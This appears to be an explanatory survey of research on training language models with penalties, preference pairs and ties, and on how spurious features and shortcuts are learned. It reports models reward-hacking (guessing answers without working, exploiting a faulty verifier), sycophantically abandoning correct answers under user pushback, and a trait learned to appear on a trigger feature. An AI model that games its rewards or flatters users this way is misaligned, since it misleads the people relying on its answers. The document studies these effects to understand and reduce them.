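Reinforcement learning can show what a penalty does by itself because it scores each attempt separately, whereas DPO always compares a rejected answer with a preferred one. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on only their correct attempts or only their wrong ones. Penalizing wrong attempts alone worked about as well as standard methods that use both.

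### Splitting the reward in two

The model attempts a problem x, and a verifier gives the attempt +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{correct } y} \pi(y \mid x) \;+ \sum_{\text{wrong } y} \pi(y \mid x)$$

The first sum rewards correct attempts, and the second penalises wrong ones. Positive-only training uses only the first sum, and negative-only training uses only the second. Positive-only training resembles rejection fine-tuning, except that the model keeps making new attempts as it changes during training.

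Over all possible solutions, the two sums have the same gradient, because the probabilities add up to 1 and any probability the wrong solutions lose goes to the correct ones. They differ in practice because training uses only a few attempts per problem, eight in this study. Rewarding the correct solutions among the eight takes probability from all other solutions, including correct ones the model didn't happen to write, while penalising the wrong ones moves their probability to all other solutions.

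### Where the removed probability goes

Zhu and colleagues work out what one update does to the score of each possible next token. If the model wrote token y in a wrong attempt, the push on token v is proportional to

$$\begin{cases} -\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ +\pi_y\,\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

In a correct attempt, both signs are reversed. (The loss used in training divides by the token's old probability, which removes the shared factor π_y but leaves the directions unchanged.)

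As in the example of likelihood displacement, the model can halve the 100 dollars, double it or make some other mistake, and here each option is one token. If the model doubles, it gets the wrong answer and receives a penalty. The table shows the effect of this penalty for two invented starting points, with a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training.

| Next step | Before | Push | After | Before | Push | After |
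|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve (correct) | 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.560 | 0.10 | +0.03 | 0.097 |
| Double (penalised) | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.235 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.228 |
| Other mistake | 0.20 | +0.06 | 0.205 | 0.60 | +0.18 | 0.675 |

In the first case, nearly all the removed probability goes to the correct step, because the model already favoured it. In the second, the other mistake gains so much probability that the correct step becomes slightly less likely. The model will make that other mistake more often and receive penalties for it too, so the correct step should become more likely in the long run. But this can take many attempts, and it works only if the model sometimes writes the correct step.

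Suppose the third option in the first case is a second valid method instead of a mistake. Rewarding an attempt that halves would lower this method's probability from 0.20 to 0.17, whereas penalising an attempt that doubles would raise it slightly. Repeated rewards can therefore narrow a model to one way of solving a problem.

The factor 1 − π_y also limits changes to tokens that already have a probability near 1, such as those in routine grammar, because a token with probability 0.99 gets almost no update. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, negative-only training stops updating on that problem.

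### Training on only one kind of attempt

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. For comparison, they also used PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from both correct and incorrect attempts. For each test problem, they drew 256 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 from Qwen3-4B. The table gives pass@k on MATH for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent.

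| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Both, rewards scaled to 0.1 | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

Negative-only training raised pass@1 by 12.5 points without rewarding any correct solutions, and its pass@k never fell below the untrained model's. At k = 256, the two were equal on MATH and on AMC23, another set of competition problems. On AIME 2025, negative-only training reached 53.3%, compared with 46.7% for the untrained model, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

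Positive-only training also raised pass@1, but it made the model worse than the untrained one when both were allowed many attempts. Zhu and colleagues report that the trained model fell behind when the number of attempts, k, exceeded 8. On MATH it was already behind at k = 4, while on AIME 2025 the two models were nearly level at several larger values of k.

Qwen3-4B can answer with or without a long stretch of "thinking" first. The researchers trained and tested it with thinking off, knowing that it could do better with thinking on, when it scores 94.5% on MATH at pass@1 and 97.8% at pass@64. Negative-only training brought the non-thinking mode to 94.0% and 98.0%, and GRPO brought it to 93.9% and 98.2%. Positive-only training brought no improvement and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. It seems to have reinforced the way the model was already answering, even though the model was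 capable of a better one.

In line with this account, the entropy of the first model's next-token probabilities stayed close to its original level under negative-only training and dropped quickly under positive-only training. PPO and GRPO fell in between. *EAPO* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions.

### Less success on other models

Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy declines noticeably if negative-only training goes on for hundreds of updates. Keeping the rewards but scaling them to a tenth of their size, as in the table's last row, avoided the decline.

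In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models for 300 steps and found that both correct and wrong attempts were necessary. Training a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either kind alone helped, but less than training on both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned from a stronger model's long solutions, and training it on either kind alone made it worse. The version trained only on wrong attempts scored lower on the training problems than the one trained only on correct attempts, but higher on new problems.

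The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, shows how training on only correct or only wrong attempts can fail. When trained only on correct attempts, it wrote shorter and shorter solutions until it guessed the answer without any working. Training on correct answers created this shortcut, and the reward rose again as the model adopted it. When trained only on wrong attempts, the model gave less and less probability to its likely tokens and eventually wrote garbled text, because a penalty moves probability to other tokens, including nonsensical ones.

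It isn't settled which tokens in a wrong attempt should get the penalty. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) argues that penalties are useful where the model is uncertain and mostly add noise where it is confident. But Tang and colleagues got better results by strengthening the penalty on the most probable fifth of tokens early in training. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.2% on three mathematics tests with the stronger penalty and 50.8% without it.

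### Gains that need no information about errors

A rise in accuracy after negative-only training doesn't prove that the model learned from its errors. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models Zhu and colleagues used, improved noticeably on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that training with such rewards makes Qwen2.5 recall answers it had memorised.

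Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a version of OLMo 2 trained on "questions" made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Zhu and colleagues don't report a run that penalised attempts at random, so we can't tell how much of their 12.5-point gain depended on the penalised attempts being wrong.

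### What penalties can do about a shortcut

Negative-only training has a clear advantage over training on correct solutions because it gives the model nothing to copy. The model would not train on the wallet solution, with its false 200-dollar claim, because the solution's answer is right. Penalizing an attempt that made the same claim and wrongly answered 155 would make the claim less likely.

However, a habit that always works on the training problems, such as subtracting every discount, avoids the penalty and gains some of the probability that penalised attempts lose. The step that replaces a penalised one also depends on which steps the model already finds likely, so if the next most likely step is another shortcut, the model will use that shortcut more often.

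The experiments don't show how often this happens, because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and diversity, not whether a model relied on a spurious feature. High entropy doesn't rule out such reliance, since a model could word its solutions in many different ways and still subtract the discount every time.

Penalties can also create a spurious association if the verifier is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and the verifier had usually rejected these because of their language, format or notation. Penalising these answers teaches a model to avoid a notation. Accepting wrong answers can be worse. In a controlled arithmetic experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared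 with 85.6% under an accurate checker.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness, because a model can reason badly and still pick the right option. FAPO lowers the reward for such flawed positives. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) instead changes the wrong options so that bad reasoning is more likely to lead to one of them, and the ordinary penalty then applies.

### Near misses

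That approach relies on wrong answers that look right. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested directly whether plausible wrong answers teach more than obvious ones. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong answers, and scored each option by

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi^{+}(a \mid q) - \log \pi^{-}(a \mid q)$$

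The second copy imitates wrong answers, so subtracting its log-probability penalizes those answers. This design let the researchers vary the number and kind of wrong answers while holding everything else fixed.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% after fine-tuning on 6,615 correct answers, and 81.2% with the wrong-answer copy added. Most of the gain came early, when going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average, and leaving them out made little difference. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge, since it could hardly have learned it from a few hundred wrong answers.

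They then compared three sources of wrong answers. Near misses were the question's own wrong options, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt. Irrelevant answers came from other science questions, and unrelated ones, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different test. Near misses helped the most, but even unrelated answers brought accuracy to 70%.

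Some of the gain may come from a spurious feature. The near misses and the wrong options in the test come from the same source, so the second copy could learn how question writers phrase a wrong option. This is especially a concern for HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings and accuracy rose from 84.7% to 96.3%. But phrasing can't fully explain the advantage of near misses over irrelevant answers, because both are wrong options from ARC. The method only scores given answers and can't easily write solutions, so the result may not apply to worked solutions in mathematics.

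### Wrong solutions written to be plausible

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to worked solutions. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. A properly formatted solution earned 1 point if its answer was wrong, plus bonuses if a reward model and a judge model rated its reasoning highly. A solution with a correct answer earned only a small bonus for good reasoning, and a badly formatted solution lost a point. Without the formatting penalty, the model could have earned the point for a wrong answer by leaving out the answer box.

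The researchers then used DPO on three models that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. The preferred solutions were each model's own correct ones, and the rejected solutions came either from the new generator or from ordinary wrong attempts. The table gives the plain average over seven tests, five in mathematics and two in science. (The averages that Di and colleagues print are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

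| Model | Reinforcement learning only | + DPO, ordinary wrong solutions | + DPO, plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible wrong solutions worked better than ordinary ones for every model, and the ordinary ones did harm. But the plausible ones improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, much less than the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. The largest Qwen model's average rose only because its ARC score rose by 4.8 points, and three of its seven scores fell. Fine-tuning on wrong solutions as if they were correct has helped elsewhere, but here it lowered the average for all three models.

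Di and colleagues believe that plausible wrong solutions force a model to make finer distinctions. According to an automatic annotator's labels, ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic, whereas the plausible ones more often applied a wrong theorem or fact within an orderly argument. The reward model also scored the plausible solutions almost as highly as correct ones, but those scores are weak evidence of quality because the generator was trained to score well on that same reward model.

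Near misses are also appealing for removing shortcuts. If a wrong solution matches a correct one in layout, length and tone, the model can't learn to favour any of these by comparing the two. The remaining difference is more likely to be the mistake.

### Penalising careless reasoning without an answer key

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, found a way to penalise errors without knowing which answers are right. The model attempts a problem and then writes an instruction that would make it reason badly on that problem, for example by acting as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of each token in the attempt twice, with and without the instruction. The penalty on a token depends on how much the bad instruction raises its probability:

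$$G_t = \max\big(0,\; \pi_{\text{careless}}(y_t) - \pi_{\text{normal}}(y_t)\big)$$

Suppose the attempt doubles the 100 dollars, and the frozen copy gives this step a probability of 0.3 normally and 0.7 under the bad instruction. The step's weight is the difference, 0.4. A comma whose probability rises from 0.985 to 0.990 gets a weight of 0.005.

The new penalty is G_t / (2 − π), where π is the token's current probability. The usual penalty, −log(1 − π), lowers a token's score in proportion to π, so it affects near-certain tokens most. For a token with probability 0.99 and equal weights, the downward push is 0.99 with the usual penalty and about 0.01 with the new one. Another term keeps the model close to its original probabilities. Without this term, training collapsed at around step 120.

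They trained three Qwen3 models on MATH problems without the answers and tested them on seven mathematics test sets, with thinking switched off. The penalty raised average accuracy by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for the 4-billion and 6.0 for the 8-billion. The opposite approach, in which a model imitates the probabilities it would give if it could see the correct solution, gained 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3 points. Imitation also made the 4-billion-parameter model less likely to question itself. On three competition tests, the number of words such as "Wait" fell from 3.6 to 2.2 per answer with imitation but rose to 7.5 with the penalty.

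When Pei and colleagues replaced the bad instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, the method worked nearly as well. This casts doubt on the explanation that the models learned to avoid specific flaws, because the articles contain no information about how to get a wallet problem wrong. Any distraction may make the frozen copy favour careless continuations, or the penalty may mainly shift the model towards the longer, self-questioning style it already uses when thinking is on, much as negative-only training did for Qwen3-4B.

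Still, unlike outcome-based penalties, this kind doesn't depend on an attempt failing. With an instruction such as "always subtract the discount", it could penalise a habit that gives the right answer to every training problem. It would also penalise the subtraction where it is correct. Nobody seems to have tested this use, and as with inoculation prompting, the developer would have to know about the habit first.

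### Starting from a planted error

Another option is to teach a model to recover from a bad step instead of avoiding it. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write first steps that each contained one error. Some errors were in calculation, such as a flipped sign, and others were in reasoning, such as a misapplied rule. One step inverts a fraction in the formula for the interior angle of a regular polygon, which gives a seven-sided shape angles of 252 degrees.

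They trained Qwen3-4B on 500 MATH problems with these steps placed at the start of its own answer, and rewarded it only if it still reached the right result. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100, first from a clean start and then after a planted error.

| Training | Clean start | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, no planted errors | 41 | 19 |
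| Calculation errors planted | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors planted | 38 | 23 |
| Both kinds planted | 41 | 24 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from a clean start by 10 points but did not improve recovery. Planting both kinds of error kept the 10-point gain and seemed to improve recovery. However, the difference in recovery, between 19 and 24, is smaller than its standard error of about 6, and the researchers acknowledge that the error bars overlap. Their claim that ordinary training makes a model more vulnerable is based on a single problem.

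Even if the effect is real, recovering from an error is different from unlearning it. Planting the 200-dollar claim in the wallet problem would strengthen the false connection between that claim and the halving, and would not train the model to stop making the claim. A model that recovers reliably would also avoid later penalties for the claim, because its attempts would end in the right answer.

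## Can comparing good and bad answers teach new shortcuts?

DPO trains on the difference between a good answer and a bad one, so it hardly changes a feature that both share. If every solution sounds like a brisk tutor, the model keeps that voice. But any feature that is more common in either the good or the bad answers, such as length or headings, can become a new shortcut.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues observed this in models that recommend products (*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, 2026). Popular items were more common among the preferred answers, and after DPO the models recommended popular items more often and rare ones less often.

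### How a spurious feature gains weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out how this happens in a simplified model. Each answer has a list of numerical features φ, and the model gives the answer a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where θ contains one weight per feature. Some features are causal, such as sound reasoning, and others are spurious, such as length. For this *log-linear* model, the DPO loss on a pair becomes

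$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta \cdot \Delta\phi\big)$$

where θ̃ is the change in the weights since the start of training and Δφ is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's.

If the scores stay small, σ is nearly a straight line, and one can solve for the weights at which training settles. With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, the solution of Moya and colleagues reduces to

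$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

Here μ is the average difference in a feature between preferred and rejected answers, and Σ is the average product of two such differences. The term with μ_s is the first route to a spurious weight, in which preferred answers are longer on average. The term with Σ_cs is the second, in which differences in length correlate with differences in quality. In the table, μ_c is 0.2, Σ_cc and Σ_ss are 1, and the weight is in units of 2/β.

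| Average difference in length (μ_s) | Link between length and quality (Σ_cs) | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.13 |

In the second row, preferred and rejected answers are equally long on average, yet the model learns a negative weight on length. The preferred answer tends to be longer when it is much better and shorter when it is only slightly better. The negative weight helps the model rank the close pairs, which it would otherwise rank with the least confidence.

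In the third row, the two routes cancel. Moya and colleagues prove only that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning outside such special cases. One important special case occurs when people choose between answers by the same logistic formula that DPO fits, and the model can measure every feature that guides their choices. The two terms then cancel exactly, and length gets no weight, however closely it tracks quality. Real models measure quality imperfectly, so length can give them extra information about which answer won. For instance, a model that can't reliably check a proof gains more from relying on the proof's layout.

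### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Moya and colleagues split the error on new kinds of data into two parts. The first comes from the limited number of training pairs and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of that number, so four times as many pairs halve it. The second comes from the weights the model would learn from unlimited data. Those weights depend on μ and Σ, which describe how the developer made the pairs, so making more pairs the same way only gives a more precise estimate of the same spurious weight.

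Moya and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network on artificial data, then testing it on data where the correlation between the spurious features and quality was reversed. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, their plain-language account of the work, reports that accuracy on the reversed data stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

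### Ties

Their remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and to choose the preferred answer in each pair at random. In mathematics, a tie could be two sound solutions to the same problem, one with headings and one without.

When two solutions are equally sound and a coin flip decides which is labelled better, DPO pushes the weight on a spurious feature, such as headings, towards zero. Suppose the model scores the solution with headings 2 points higher after scaling by β. If the coin picks that solution, DPO raises the gap with a gradient of size 1 − σ(2), or about 0.12, but if the coin picks the other one, DPO lowers the gap with a gradient of size 0.88. Over many such ties the gap shrinks, because the two gradients balance only at zero. The ties don't directly change the weight on sound reasoning, since both solutions are equally sound.

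In a simple case where the spurious features vary equally in all directions, the weights shrink to at most this fraction of their former size:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\,s^2}$$

α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, λ measures how much the spurious features differ within ordinary pairs, and s² measures how much they differ within ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties, and their spurious features differ five times as much by this measure, the fraction is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25), or 0.375.

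Moya and colleagues also tested ties on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which learned to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby didn't affect which was better, but they were correlated with quality in the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new pairs of hotels.

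| Training pairs | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With ties that differ little in spurious details | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties that differ greatly in spurious details | 92 | 83 | 87 |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the difference between the last two rows can't come from extra training. But a model that ignored the spurious details should do about equally well on all three tests. Scores of 92, 83 and 87 suggest either that the model still used those details to some extent or that the tests differ in difficulty.

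A developer could instead add pairs in which the better answer has less of the spurious feature, as Murray and colleagues did in effect when they added correct answers about real inventions. *Tie training* acknowledges that such pairs shrink the feature's weight more per example than ties do. But the developer has to know what the feature is, and too many of these pairs would teach the model to avoid it. Ties stop changing the weight once it reaches zero, and they can also weaken features that nobody has identified, if the answers in some ties happen to differ in those features.

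One reader of the post objected that changing the data until the correlation weakens is close to cheating. The reply was that this change is especially easy, since nobody has to work out which of two similar answers is slightly better. Spurious features are also likely to distort that judgement. But somebody still has to judge that the answers are equally good, and ties can't correct a bias that also affects this second judgement.

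This is a serious limitation for worked solutions. An outcome verifier would rate the wallet solution, with its false 200-dollar claim, as highly as a clean solution. Treating the two as a tie would train the model to favor neither, despite the false claim. Identifying ties therefore requires checking the steps as well as the answers.

### Choosing which ties to use

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked which ties are worth training on. If a model already scores both answers equally, the tie changes nothing. For the log-linear model, they derive each tie's *influence*, the predicted fall in the model's reliance on spurious features if a little of that tie is added to the training:

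$$A_j \propto \tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right) \times a_j$$

The margin m_j, the gap between the two answers' scores, determines how strongly the tie pushes. The alignment a_j measures whether that push reduces the reliance, after accounting for how the other weights readjust. Some ties would increase the reliance. Choosing the ties with the highest influence is best as long as their total weight in training is small.

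Calculating the alignment takes a lot of compute for a neural network, but the margin requires only running the model on both answers. The researchers prove that if the spurious differences among the ties follow a bell curve of the same shape as those in the ordinary data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m·tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 then has about twelve times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.5, and the best rule that uses only margins is to pick the ties with the largest absolute margins.

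They tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a new version of the hotel choice. The other used pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, with the safe one always preferred. In most of its training pairs, they inserted more blue diamond emojis into the safe answer than into the unsafe one. To make a tie, they copied another hotel's spurious details into the better hotel's profile in the hotel task, and removed every emoji from the safe answer in the safety task. The sensitivity in the table is the average squared gap between the scores of two answers that should score the same, so a model that ignores the spurious feature gets zero.

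| Task | Ties added | Accuracy, correlation reversed (%) | Accuracy, correlation removed (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | None | 30.5 | 73.4 | 27.4 |
| | 500 at random | 74.6 | 85.7 | 5.1 |
| | 500 with the largest margins | 92.1 | 92.9 | 1.4 |
| | All 2,000 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 0.5 |
| Emojis | None | – | 71.1 | 20.7 |
| | 500 at random | 59.3 | 77.5 | 5.2 |
| | 500 with the largest margins | 68.4 | 81.3 | 2.1 |
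| | All 2,000 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 0.7 |

On hotels, choosing ties by margin did about as well as choosing them by influence, and on emojis it did better, though it takes less compute. The larger Qwen3-4B relied even more on the spurious hotel details. Trained without ties, it was right on 12.7% of the reversed pairs. In a single run, adding 500 ties chosen by margin raised this to 62.6%, compared with 27.2% for 500 random ties.

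In the hotel data, using the spurious details as well as price, distance and stars can improve a model's predictions in training, because the score that decides the better hotel includes a random part that the profile doesn't reveal, and the spurious details usually track the whole score. A model that stops using them can therefore lose accuracy where the correlation still holds. On the emoji task, accuracy on pairs like those in training fell from 96.1% to 92.6% with all the ties, although on hotels it didn't fall.

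Moya and colleagues warn that accuracy can be misleading in tests of this kind. A model that has learned the opposite shortcut, such as preferring fewer emojis, will also do well when the correlation is reversed, so they also tested with the correlation removed. Even on that test, a model can become more accurate without becoming less sensitive to the spurious details. When they continued training the existing hotel model on ties instead of starting afresh, its accuracy with the correlation removed rose to 86.9%, but its sensitivity ended at 32.8, higher than before. Setlur and colleagues didn't measure sensitivity to the inserted steps, so their models could likewise have recovered accuracy after per-step DPO without becoming less sensitive to those steps.

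The researchers made all these ties by changing a feature they knew about. Nobody has yet shown that ties work on natural preference data, or how best to make them when the spurious feature is unknown.

### Pairs that always come from the same two models

Developers can unknowingly introduce a spurious difference between preferred and rejected answers when they choose which models write them. One easy way to make preference pairs is to have a large model write every preferred answer and a small model write every rejected one. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) calculate how well a single feature then predicts which answer is labeled preferred.

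Suppose the large model uses bold text in a share p_c of its answers and the small model in a share p_r, independently of each other. A classifier picks the answer with bold text and guesses when both or neither have it. It is right whenever only the preferred answer has bold text, and half the time when the two match:

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r)$$

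If bold text is more common in the rejected answers, the classifier can pick the answer without it, so in general the accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose 90% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected answers contain bold text, independently of each other. Only the preferred answer then has bold text in 72% of pairs, and a classifier that looks only at bold text gets these right. Both answers have it in 18% of pairs and neither does in 8%, so the classifier guesses on this 26% and gets half of them right. Its total accuracy is 85%.

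An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut. Suppose the large model uses bold text in 90% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its programming answers, while the small model uses it in 20% and 90%. In an even mix of the two subjects, bold text doesn't predict which model wrote an answer. But a model trained on this dataset can tell mathematics from programming and learn a separate shortcut for each, both 85% accurate.

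With a pool of models, the gap varies from pair to pair. If it is +0.7 in half the pairs and −0.5 in the other half, the average is 0.1 and the accuracy falls to 55%. Pooling would not remove the gap for a feature that better models generally use more often.

### What single pairs did to accuracy

To test this, Curci and colleagues started from a preference dataset for the small model OLMo2-1B, in which many models had written the answers and a judge model had ranked them. They kept the prompts and made five new datasets, each with answers from a different pair of models. DPO on the original data raised OLMo2-1B's average on four tests by 4.80 percentage points. DPO on the single-pair datasets changed it by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with a mean change of −0.14.

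During training, models separated preferred from rejected answers about 27 percentage points more accurately on the single-pair data, but they gained less on the tests. An easy shortcut would produce this pattern, and length is one candidate. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. The pairs from OLMo 2 models had no such length bias and still gave poor results, so length can't be the only cause.

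The researchers therefore counted formatting features in GSM8K solutions, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. For one of the OLMo 2 pairs, a simple classifier using only these features scored a randomly chosen preferred solution higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, the figure was 100%.

If the problem is the style of two models, adding more models should help. The researchers made another dataset with nine models, which they ranked by scores on standard tests instead of using a judge. The table shows the average change across seven tests, in percentage points.

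| Trained model | Original data with a judge | Single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Using more models helped in three of four cases, but much less than using the original data, and most of the gain was in following instructions. On GSM8K, the nine-model data raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered Qwen1.5-4B's by 3.1. Curci and colleagues didn't retrain the models without the formatting differences, so the evidence that these differences caused the poor results is indirect.

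Setlur and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling both solutions in a pair from the same model. Per-step pairs reduce the difference further because both solutions share an opening. The problem is more likely with Di and colleagues' plausible wrong solutions, because one specially trained model wrote every rejected solution and the model being trained wrote every preferred one. That model could learn to recognise the generator's style instead of its mistakes, which may be one reason the gains were so small.

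### A trait that no single answer shows

A trained model can pick up a difference between two models even when readers find nothing wrong with any answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, objected in 11 ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer.

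OLMo-3-7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In part of its preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3-32B itself switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on this part alone raised OLMo-3-7B's rate to 35%. When the labels were swapped, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The data contain almost no conversations that could teach this behaviour directly. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 examples, each time reasonably. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by a detection method made little difference. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so no check of individual answers would find it.

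Imitating the same preferred answers through SFT raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. DPO's own increase was also less than half as large when a judge had selected the answers from a pool of 23 models. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO. The swapped labels show that contrast can also suppress a trait, but this worked only because the researchers had a second model without the trait, and it meant training the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers.

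### When single pairs work well

Other experiments found no loss of accuracy from single pairs. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are weak. They trained Tülu-3-8B on pairs whose preferred answers came from a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The resulting model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official version, which had learned from much better answers. When the preferred answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.5 points, even though Llama is worse than Tülu 3 at GSM8K.

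Curci and colleagues trained different and mostly smaller models on different prompts, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Whether single pairs help probably depends on how much the answers differ in quality compared with style. A model with a good average score can still have learned a new shortcut. When Blank and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B on answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled, which standard accuracy tests wouldn't reveal.

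### Comparing SFT, DPO and KTO on planted features

Shuieh and colleagues compared imitation and contrast on the same planted features by training 162 model checkpoints with SFT, DPO and KTO. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The tasks were mathematics, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about documents.

The study put the word cue in 10% of the pairs at the lower level and 90% at the higher level. If the solutions in the other pairs don't differ in this cue, choosing by the word is right 55% of the time at the lower level and 95% at the higher. The preference methods held up better than SFT in mathematics, even though one of them, DPO, trains on exactly this difference between solutions. SFT did better on questions about documents. Planting more examples often, but not always, lowered accuracy.

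So a model won't necessarily rely on a predictive cue, at least not enough to lower its accuracy. Presumably it also matters how hard the real task is and how easily the model can already do it. The study compares light contamination with heavy contamination but has no uncontaminated baseline, because even the cleanest training sets contain the feature in 10% of examples. It therefore can't show how much harm the light contamination did, or whether any method would have outperformed the others on clean data.

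### When clean examples sharpen an association

Contrast can also arise between examples in ordinary fine-tuning, without preference pairs. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples associated with an unwanted trait, whose prompts all shared an identifying feature. These examples had little effect by themselves. When the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same task, without the feature or the trait, the models learned to show the trait whenever the feature was present.

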